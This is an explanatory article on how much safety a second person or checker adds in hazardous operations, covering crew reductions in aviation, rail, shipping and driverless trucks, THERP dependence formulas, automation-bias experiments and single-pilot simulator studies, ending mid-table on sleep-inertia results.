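# Human review and redundancy in automated operation of hazardous machinery and vehicles

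## What a second person does, and how crews became smaller

Crew complement is the number and roles of the people who must be present to operate a vehicle or plant. Since the 1950s, airlines, railroads and shipping companies have reduced it step by step as equipment took over particular jobs, and developers of self-driving vehicles now want to reduce it to zero. Whether a reduction is safe depends on what the person being removed was doing, which can be hard to determine.

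Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh developer of self-driving trucking systems, began running driverless trucks on public roads in 2025 with an observer in the back seat. Weeks later, the truck maker PACCAR, whose trucks still contained prototype parts, asked Aurora to move the observer into the driver's seat, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora said that the request did not stem from a safety or technical problem, and that the observer never touched the controls, only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns, and "could be in any seat". In July 2026 the company launched a new generation of trucks with nobody in the front seats, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). A roadside-assistance worker still rides in the rear on some trips, but does not supervise the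 driving. But PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved running without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

### The jobs of a second person

Most people think of the second person's job as catching errors. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other, the "pilot monitoring", watches the instruments and the flying pilot. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviews eye-tracking studies of how pilots divide this work. During takeoff in good visibility, the flying pilot looks outside more, while the monitoring pilot looks more at airspeed and the aircraft's systems display. On approach, both look mostly out of the window, so the second pilot adds less coverage, although the monitoring pilot still scans more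 displays.

A second pilot can also take over after incapacitation, the partial or complete loss of the ability to do the job. Estimates of its frequency vary widely. Sarter and colleagues cite an Australian figure of one case in 34,000 flights. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, a paper by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues on flying airliners with fewer pilots, cites an FAA study of US flights from 1993 to 1998 that found 39 cases, or one in about 2.2 million flying hours. Even if every flight in the Australian figure lasted ten hours, that rate would be more than six times the American one. Definitions probably explain part of the gap, since the FAA study counted only crew members who could perform no flight duties. Milder cases can be harder to deal with. Sarter and colleagues describe "subtle" incapacitation, in which a pilot looks well, stays conscious and may not know that anything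 is wrong. This is hard to notice from the next seat and even harder to notice from the ground.

In an emergency, two people can share the work. One pilot keeps the aircraft on a safe path while the other runs checklists and talks to air traffic control. Train crews divide the work in a similar way even on an ordinary day. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the cars, handles the radio and paperwork, and deals with mechanical trouble. The US Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022) cites research in which this arrangement left the engineer free to concentrate on the train.

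A second person may also keep an operator awake and attentive. Captain Moll, the UK's chief marine accident investigator, wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and that under-stimulated people find other things to do (reported in Riviera, 2025). On a ship's bridge, these include using a phone and falling asleep. A colleague can talk to the officer or notice when the officer goes quiet, though two bored people can both fall asleep.

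Deterring shortcuts is harder to observe, because a shortcut that nobody took leaves no evidence, but cases where deterrence failed are easier to find. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes ships on which crews falsified logbooks and watch schedules, or switched off the alarm meant to detect an inactive officer. Some of those crews were near the legal minimum size and had maintenance to finish, and a second person under the same pressure does little to deter shortcuts.

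Some emergency and routine tasks need people on the scene. After an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, the grain train's engineer and conductor moved about 70 loaded oil cars away from the fire. The Federal Railroad Administration argued in 2019 that a good plan for getting railroad employees to an accident quickly could achieve the same result, but said in 2022 that no federal rule required railroads to have such a plan. The Indiana Rail Road, a regional line that pioneered one-person crews in the United States, used fewer of them when its business shifted from long single-cargo trains to local deliveries. The agency's interpretation is that a lone operator on local work would have to keep climbing down to throw switches and couple cars.

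### Kinds of check

Redundancy means having more than one person or device able to do a safety task, so that one failure does not cause an accident. A second person provides redundancy only for tasks that person can do. Redundancy also weakens with dependence, which is how much more likely a second checker is to fail when the first has failed.

A second-person check is any step in which another person verifies, monitors or approves what the first person or a machine does. In an independent check, the second person works without seeing or relying on the first answer. Independence is easy to lose. Sarter and colleagues describe an emergency procedure in which the captain takes the controls and the radio, stabilises the aircraft, explains how the situation looks, and then asks the first officer, "What are you finding?" The first officer has just heard the captain's opinion, so the reply is not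 independent by the strict definition, although they describe it as an independent assessment.

Continuous monitoring means watching the work as it happens and being able to intervene. It can catch an error before it causes harm, but it requires the sustained attention that Moll doubts people can give. Requiring approval stops the work until someone gives it, which can prevent a bad action but also delay a good one. At Casselton, the train crew had to call a supervisor for permission before moving the oil cars. After-the-fact review cannot prevent the action under review, though it may prevent the next one. It also requires a record, and MAIB found that some ships' voyage data recorders did not log whether the bridge alarm was on, so inspectors had no record of it to review.

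A person checking a machine is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film and had ignored alerts to hold the wheel, did not intervene. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. At the UK Post Office, misplaced trust in a faulty accounting system, which was not an AI system, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault. Many people there could have acted as a second check, but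 adding another reader of the same wrong output does not help much if that reader trusts it too.

### Five changes that people call removal

The plainest case is that the person goes, as Aurora's observer did. Any remaining work then falls to colleagues, to equipment or to nobody.

A company may instead move the person to a remote post. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has staff in the United States and the Philippines who help when a car cannot resolve a situation. Its chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers guide the cars but do not drive them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). They can explain an unusual obstacle to the car, but they are not on board to take the wheel.

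One person may also be shared among several machines. In the single-pilot scheme that Matessa and colleagues outline, a ground operator would read checklists and make cross-checks for several aircraft in normal flight, and an aircraft in trouble would get a dedicated operator. There are enough operators as long as emergencies are rare and come one at a time. A storm or a failed data link could put several aircraft in trouble together, which would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

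A device can do part of the second person's job. US locomotives carry an "alerter", which is described in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruling on train crews. If the alerter detects no activity from the engineer for a set period, it sounds alarms and flashes lights, and if the engineer still does not respond, it brakes the train. This covers part of what a conductor does when an engineer falls asleep or collapses, but it does not help when an engineer is awake and has misread an order.

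Finally, the person may stay but check actions only after they happen. A reviewer who used to approve each action now reads a log, or a sample of it. This is the easiest of the five changes to miss, because the organisation still employs a reviewer and may still describe the work as reviewed.

### How crews shrank

Long-range airliners such as the Boeing Stratocruiser needed five people on the flight deck: a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) attributes this to the technology of the day. US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to about two by the end of the 1990s. In the steam era, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2022) notes, up to five crafts, each with its own union, could work on one train, so a change in crew size was also a labour dispute.

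| Where | Who left | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Flight deck | Radio operator, who tuned the equipment and reported positions | Better voice communication equipment |
| Flight deck | Navigator, who worked with charts and a sextant | Inertial navigation and similar equipment |
| Flight deck | Flight engineer, who watched the aircraft's systems on analogue gauges | Better engines and systems, and better tools for monitoring them |
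| US train | Fireman, who fed the engine with coal | The end of steam locomotives |
| US train | Brakeman | Portable radios, which let the conductor move from the rear to the front of the train |
| US train | Staff at the rear who monitored brake pressure | The end-of-train device |

Automatic train control also helped by guarding against some of the engineer's errors. But some of the jobs in the table remained after the people who did them were gone. Matessa and colleagues point out that the captain and first officer still navigate, talk on the radio and manage the engines, using equipment that has made each task much lighter. The earlier crew reductions worked because the workload was reduced until two people could handle it.

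Crews on large airliners then stopped shrinking, and two pilots remain the minimum under international rules, as Harris (2022) explains in *Single-pilot airline operations*. The journal paper *Enhanced ground support* attributes the halt largely to the way two pilots make up for each other's mistakes and incapacitation, which a lighter workload does not replace. Two proposals would reduce crews further. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), usually called reduced crew operations in American papers, would leave one pilot alone at the controls in cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. The attraction is largely financial. Matessa and colleagues estimate a 25% saving in pilot costs on long flights that now carry two full crews, and about 50% in cockpit crew costs with a single pilot. They also regard the step from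 two pilots to one as significantly harder than the steps from five to two, because a lone pilot may need another person to help solve a complex problem or to land the aircraft.

Ships traditionally have an officer of the watch and a lookout on duty at night. In the 1990s, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, argued over whether the officer could stand watch alone. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues* reported at the time that pressure from several countries had stopped trials of solo watchkeeping, but that the IMO had then agreed to continue them until the end of 1997. UK guidance in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision* still calls for a separate, dedicated lookout in darkness and poor visibility. International rules have also required a bridge watch alarm since 2009. The alarm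 backs up the officer but doesn't formally replace the lookout, although in practice some crews have gone without both the alarm and the lookout.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the first global code for autonomous cargo ships. It is voluntary for now, with a binding version planned to take effect in 2032. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Physical tasks are harder to move ashore. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) lists some that are difficult with nobody on board, such as releasing the brake to drop an anchor and catching a line to rig an emergency tow.

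Regulators in these industries have settled on much the same test, an equivalent level of safety, which means the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The new code's standard is safety comparable to that of conventional ships, and the US train crew rule lets large railroads use a one-person crew if it is "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. Most of the difficulty is in finding evidence that could show whether an operation passes the test.

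### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can be used to calculate how much a second checker would add for a given error rate and degree of dependence, but not to determine those two values.

Controlled experiments can put one-person and two-person crews through the same failure, so differences in results can be attributed to crew size. Simulators also let researchers stage emergencies that might not happen at an airline for years. But these experiments are not fully realistic, because volunteers expect something to go wrong and a session lasts hours, whereas boredom and habit build up over months. Many experiments measure strain as well as mistakes. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on which operators rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and their own performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate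 how sleepy they feel at that moment, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting to stay awake).

Accident rates come from real operations, but serious accidents and one-person crews are both rare. The Federal Railroad Administration said in 2019 that its data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe, and dropped an earlier proposal on crew size. In 2022 it decided that it had relied too heavily on missing data, since there were too few such trains to show whether they were less safe. The later position is better. Selection also skews the evidence. The Indiana Rail Road gave most of its lone operators set schedules, shifts shorter than the legal maximum and simple trains, so its good record is weak evidence of how safe a lone operator would be on a long night run with mixed cargo.

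Accident investigations explain in detail how things went wrong, but they are less useful for showing how often. Of 81 collisions, groundings and contacts that MAIB investigated after the bridge alarm became mandatory, 20 involved a sole watchkeeper in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many ships sailed the same way and arrived safely. Investigations can also understate the value of a second person, because an error that a colleague catches early leaves no accident to investigate.

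Surveys can reveal things investigators seldom see, such as unreported naps and checks that people sign for without doing. They also record the views of people whose jobs may depend on the results. According to the Eleventh Circuit, more than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments on the US train crew proposal supported it. Those comments came from people who chose to write in, including unions and elected officials, so they are better evidence of how strongly people felt than of how safe one-person crews are.

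## How much protection a second checker adds in theory

Suppose a person checking instruments misses a faulty reading with probability N, and an equally careful second person checks the same instruments. If their errors are independent, meaning the second person is no more likely to miss a reading when the first has missed it, the probability that both miss it is N². With N = 0.01, on average one person misses 100 of every 10,000 faulty readings, and both miss one.

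Engineers make the same calculation for machinery. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea of redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. Downer calls redundancy a "design paradigm", an assumption so widely shared that engineers and regulators use it to judge whole technologies. Redundancy appeals to regulators because it lets them calculate reliability that nobody could measure directly. US aviation rules allow a safety-critical part to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, far beyond what a laboratory can test. But if tests show that one part has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, squaring that number gives a 0.00000001 probability that two such parts both fail, with no further testing.

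The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. To find out how often two parts fail together, engineers would have to test the pair long enough to see rare double failures, which is the test they were trying to avoid. Downer argues that regulators' confidence in a new airliner really comes from the long record of earlier, similar ones. Industries with newer technology have no such record and must rely more on the calculation.

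### Why two people miss the same things

The standard correction for people comes from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US nuclear regulator that was followed by a final edition in 1983. They wrote that complete independence between an equally error-prone worker and checker is "most unusual". They judged complete dependence, in which the checker misses every error the worker makes, to be unusual too, but less so.

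According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they involve related equipment, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. Two operators from the same training course who look at the same panel in the same minute meet most of these conditions.

The protection a second check adds also depends on the kind of error. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking their own tax return. A person who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same order is likely to repeat a slip. Adding from the bottom up is better, although the same person may misread a 3 as an 8 both times. After a day's wait, the second addition is practically independent of the first. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it again the next day. If a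 client gives an accountant false but believable records, the accountant's check can't catch the falsehood.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that nine faults in ten are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each person independently misses one in ten of the rest. Each person then misses 1 fault in 100 overall, but the pair misses 1 in 1,000, ten times as many as the squaring rule predicts. Downer similarly argues that if engine designers allow only for birds under 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan will strain every engine, however much the designs differ.

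### The THERP formulas

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails if the first has failed. The table gives the formulas from the 1983 edition, as reproduced in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), and their values for N = 0.01.

| Dependence | Second person's failure probability | With N = 0.01 | Errors both miss, per 10,000 | Reduction from adding the second person |
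|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | about 6 | about 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | about 15 | about 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 | about 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 | none |

Multiplying N by the second person's failure probability gives the share of errors that get past both people. At low dependence this is 0.01 × 0.0595, or about 6 in 10,000.

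Yang and Park point out that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the second person is bound to repeat the first person's failure in a fraction a of cases, and does as well as if working alone in the rest.

Going from zero to low dependence therefore lets through almost six times as many errors. Greater individual care does not make up for this. If both people become ten times as careful, so that N = 0.001, an independent second person would cut missed errors by a factor of 1,000, but the factor is still only about 20 at low dependence and 2 at high dependence. However small N becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/a.

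Making one checker more independent reduces errors more than adding another checker. In THERP, only the immediately preceding person influences the next, so two extra checkers at high dependence would reduce errors about fourfold, while one at low dependence would reduce them about 17-fold. Swain and Guttmann admit that ignoring the first person's influence on the third is not entirely valid. If one problem misled all three people, the third would add even less protection.

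These calculations assume that one alert person is enough. If both people have to get something right, adding the second person makes failure more likely. Suppose an emergency shutdown requires two people to agree, and each independently fails to recognise the emergency 1 time in 100. The shutdown then fails about 2 times in 100, almost twice as often as with one person. Dependence between the two people's failures would lower this rate, because they would more often miss the same emergencies.

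*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes an arrangement that avoids this problem on US aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one to continue. This works because a carrier usually has little traffic around it, so aborting is almost always safe. Letting anyone stop an operation protects less when stopping is itself dangerous, as at busy airports, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

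### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the steps of roughly 5%, 15% and 50% by trying several scales and keeping the one whose results looked believable for nuclear plant work, rather than by deriving them from measurements. They rejected a logarithmic scale because its results seemed too good for human beings. With N = 0.003 and low dependence, it predicted a double failure only about 4 times in 100,000. They had previously used even steps of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped them because the gap between zero and low dependence was too wide. At N = 0.01, moving from zero to low dependence on that scale reduced the benefit of a second check from a factor of 100 to less than 4. They called the final steps "interim values" and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

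More than forty years later, analysts still use those values. Yang and Park have begun trying to replace them with measured ones. Using records of students starting up a simulated reactor, they counted how often a student who had failed one action also failed a later one. In the eight pairs of actions whose calculations they print, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Even the lowest figure is above THERP's moderate level, and would mean that a second check could reduce the chance of failure at most about fivefold.

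These estimates are probably too high. In all eight pairs of actions, at least one student failed both, and a pair without such a double failure would have scored zero. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 attempts and only one or two double failures. Yang and Park also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail the second action 0.1% of the time, although students failed the first action in these pairs in 6% to 33% of attempts. Assuming a higher rate would lower the estimates of dependence. The data, like most of the THERP chapter, describe one person's successive actions, so they are indirect evidence about two people.

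The formulas also leave out negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) includes it in the full range of dependence that it compares with THERP. Swain and Guttmann mention rivals who try harder when the other slips, but thought negative dependence was rare among cooperative plant staff. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This is closer to how people make mistakes than choosing among THERP's five levels of dependence, but analysts still have to judge the size of the effect.

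The factors of 17, 6.6 and 2 are best treated as educated guesses. It is much safer to conclude that squaring the error rate overstates the benefit, often by a lot, because that conclusion requires only modest dependence between the errors.

### How extra people can make things worse

In the table, adding a second person never reduces safety, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it can. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), a response to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

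Redundant systems can all fail from a single cause, which is known as common-cause failure. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The lines for all three ran through the same part of the fuselage. Downer recounts that the industry had considered a triple failure impossible because each system had its own pumps, power source and fluid.

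Common causes also limit how much protection extra people can add. Suppose that a false display misleads everyone who looks at it in 1 case in 1,000, and that each person independently misses 1 in 100 of the other problems. One person then misses about 11 problems in 1,000, two people both miss about 1.1, and three all miss about 1.0. The second person helps a lot, but the third adds almost nothing, because any number of people reading that display would still miss 1 problem in 1,000.

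The shared cause may be a person. Swain and Guttmann analyse a technician who calibrates three safety instruments one after another. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, all three instruments would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician sets up the test equipment only once, and a mistake in the setup, which they also put at 1 in 100, affects all three. They judge that nine times out of ten the technician would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. That leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three are wrong, a thousand times the independent figure. Downer notes that, to guard against a similar problem on twin-engine aircraft that fly long ocean routes, airlines must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

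Another of Sagan's mechanisms is shirking, in which each person relies on the others to do the work. Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because some switches were upside down. More than 100 reviewers had missed the error. Norman suspects they missed it partly because there were so many of them, but this is a guess. The reviewers might equally have worked hard from the same misleading documents, which would make the crash a common-cause failure.

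Shirking has to be severe to cancel the benefit of an independent check. If someone working alone misses 1 error in 100, two people working independently do worse only if each becomes more than ten times as careless. Under the THERP formula for high dependence, they do worse once each becomes about twice as careless. Shirking is therefore most dangerous in pairs who already tend to make the same mistakes. The theoretical paper *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that this kind of free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable than a less redundant one.

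There are signs of shirking in practice. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a review of checking for a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become habitual and superficial. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors, and those checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. Operators also began to take other safety-critical checks, including independent ones, less seriously. Error rates for the same jobs done by one person would be needed to tell whether the two-person checks did more harm than good.

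Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because a backup exists. NASA had long known of problems with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, but each primary O-ring had a second one behind it. The backup reassured the managers who decided to launch Challenger in cold weather in 1986, but the first seal failed and that led the second to fail. A crew of two might similarly accept worse weather or a longer shift because each has the other as a backup.

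An extra part can also cause an accident by itself. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because adding engines makes it less likely that they all fail but more likely that one of them destroys the aircraft. A second person who can reach the controls can likewise make a mistake that the first would not have made.

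Whether these effects usually outweigh the benefits is a separate question. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. Such a simulation shows that a mechanism could work, but the size of its effect depends on the assumptions. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Bunn adds that Sagan acknowledges this. The reply seems right, and it applies equally to crews.

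### Removing the hazard instead

Some safety engineers would look for other safeguards before adding a second checker. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They prefer replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplifying the system, or fitting an interlock, a device that physically blocks an unsafe action. For example, connectors can be shaped so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire, which doesn't rely on anyone staying alert. If such connectors prevent nine wiring errors in ten, they protect better than a second electrician at high dependence, who catches about half.

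Adding safety features can also introduce new dangers. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

Their deeper objection is that redundancy protects against random failures, while many accidents in complex systems come from design mistakes. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its designers had specified, and shut down the engines too early. Every component worked as intended, so adding a spare of each would not have helped. Similarly, if a crew's procedure is wrong, a second person whose job is to confirm that the first followed it will approve the mistake.

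One reply is that some hazards are inherent in the work. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls transport, healthcare and power generation "intrinsically and irreducibly hazardous", and argues that this is why people build so many layers of defence around them. Switching off an airliner in flight, for example, would not make it safe. Leveson and colleagues accept part of this. They write that simpler systems, whose parts depend less on one another, are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. They also agree that redundancy can reduce accidents from component failure in systems whose parts are only loosely linked. One of their examples is air traffic control, where the wide spacing between aircraft leaves time to correct a controller's mistake.

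Unlike spare parts, people can also deal with problems that no designer foresaw. Downer's example is Apollo 13, whose astronauts improvised repairs to get their damaged spacecraft home. This is a good reason to keep one person on board, but a weaker reason to keep a second.

The two positions are compatible if designers remove the hazards they can and then ask what a second person would do about the rest. The ranking by Dulac and colleagues is a general engineering judgement that doesn't measure the value of a second pilot or train conductor, so it can't settle whether to remove one. But it does mean that an operator who keeps a second person because the equipment is badly designed should probably fix the equipment first.

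### When a second person should help

If this reasoning is right, a second person should help most when the first is incapacitated, provided the second can do the whole job. Most illnesses affect only one of the pilots. If each pilot had a 1 in 34,000 chance of incapacitation per flight, the Australian figure given earlier, and the causes were unrelated, both would be incapacitated on about one flight in 1.2 billion. Causes that can affect both pilots, such as contaminated food, cockpit fumes or fatigue that puts them both to sleep, would make this more likely. A second person who is asleep elsewhere and cannot return in time should add almost no protection.

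The benefit should also be large for random slips, such as a misread number, when the checker uses a different source of information, hasn't heard the first answer, and has time to correct the error. These conditions can conflict. Watson and Sides describe the nuclear industry's "peer-checking", in which a colleague works beside the person doing the job and so is exposed to the same influences. In "independent verification", someone at a distance confirms the result later, which may be too late if a mistake takes effect immediately.

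A second checker probably adds less protection, perhaps a factor of two to seven if THERP is roughly right, when the two people share a display, training and a conversation, or when a junior checks a senior. If both people trust the same automated aid, the benefit should be in this range or below it, and crew experiments on automation bias can test this prediction. If it holds, giving the checker a different source of information should help more than adding a third person.

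A second checker should add no protection when the display, procedure or software specification is itself wrong and the checker has nothing else to compare it with, or when an AI model checks another model that makes the same mistakes. A checker who lacks the authority or time to intervene should not prevent accidents either, however many errors that person notices. A second person should do harm where a safe shutdown needs both people's consent, or where the crew takes on enough extra risk to outweigh the benefit. Such risk-taking should be visible in the records as a change in behaviour after the second person arrives, such as higher speeds or departures in worse weather.

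Researchers can measure dependence directly by planting errors and checking how often the second person misses those the first has missed. Suppose they plant 500 errors that are hard enough for each person to miss one in five. The first person misses about 100. Of those, the second should miss about 20 if the two are independent, 24 at low dependence, 31 at moderate and 60 at high. A trial of this size would easily reveal high dependence but could hardly distinguish low dependence from none. In real operations, where misses are much rarer, even low dependence could mean that the second person reduces missed errors seventeenfold rather than a hundredfold.

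## Simulator experiments with one pilot and with two

If dependence works roughly as THERP assumes, two people who trust the same automated aid should often miss the same problems. The most direct test is in *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's 1998 report to NASA on experiments she ran with Kathleen Mosier and others. They published the experiment on crews as a journal article in 2000.

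### Two people and one automated aid

Skitka first measured how an automated aid affected people working alone. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had the aid, which announced these events. They knew that it was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

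The aid gave no announcement for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions. But on the remaining 88 events, it raised the average number of correct responses from 72 to 83, which outweighed the errors it caused.

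Then 144 students did the task with the aid, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the joystick and buttons, while the "co-pilot" watched for events and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Averaged across one-person and two-person crews, they missed 1.85 of the six events the aid didn't flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either number.

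Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, others learned that they had to, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Learning about the errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.3 among students who had to check and 3.8 among those told that they could. It had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction did not reduce either kind of error. The training may have reduced only commission errors because an instruction gives people a cue to check the gauge, while omission errors occur without one.

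The safest reading of the result for pairs is that the second person was far from independent of the first but may have helped a little. If a person alone misses about 31% of unflagged events, the overall average, two independent people would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. An experiment with 48 crews of each size would probably have detected an improvement that large. At THERP's high level of dependence, a pair would miss about 1.2 of the six, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that smaller improvement.

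The participants were students with only minutes of practice, and the co-pilots had to do arithmetic. A companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center found that professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but it did not include pilots flying alone for comparison.

Eye-tracking research suggests why even experienced pilots may miss a wrong autopilot mode. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded where 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the displays that show what the automation is set to do. They often failed to check settings they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. If both pilots in a crew share these habits, the second adds little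 protection against a wrong autopilot mode.

### Two pilots, one resting, and one alone

Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, compared all three arrangements in a study by NASA and the FAA. Eighteen crews of airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator over two days and dealt with failures including unreliable airspeed readings, a hydraulic leak and the loss of electrical generators. Workload was significantly higher for lone pilots than for crews of two, and pilots rated safety and performance significantly worse when flying alone. The pilots still overcame the failures in every arrangement.

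Supporters and opponents of smaller crews can both cite this study. The 737's cockpit was built for two people, so a lone pilot might find it easier to fly in one designed for single-pilot use. But success in a few simulated emergencies is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if all 18 crews had faced the same emergency with a single pilot and coped, the true rate of failing to cope could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

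### The European experiment on sleep and boredom

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned NLR and DLR, the Dutch and German aerospace centres, to study eMCO. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the project's two simulator experiments, several literature reviews and a pilot survey. In the arrangement the project studied, one pilot flies alone in cruise for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needs to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

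Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, studied sleep inertia, the impaired thinking in the minutes after waking, in pilots woken to help in an emergency. The researchers planned to have ten crews visit their Airbus A320 simulator twice each, once with an interrupted rest and once without. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, who came once each. The researchers attributed the shortfall to the location, the hours, the lack of pay and the political sensitivity of the subject.

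The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest period. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, and the experiment's rules then required the captain to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The two crews that completed the rest period had the same fire 40 minutes after it ended. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step.

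| Step | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

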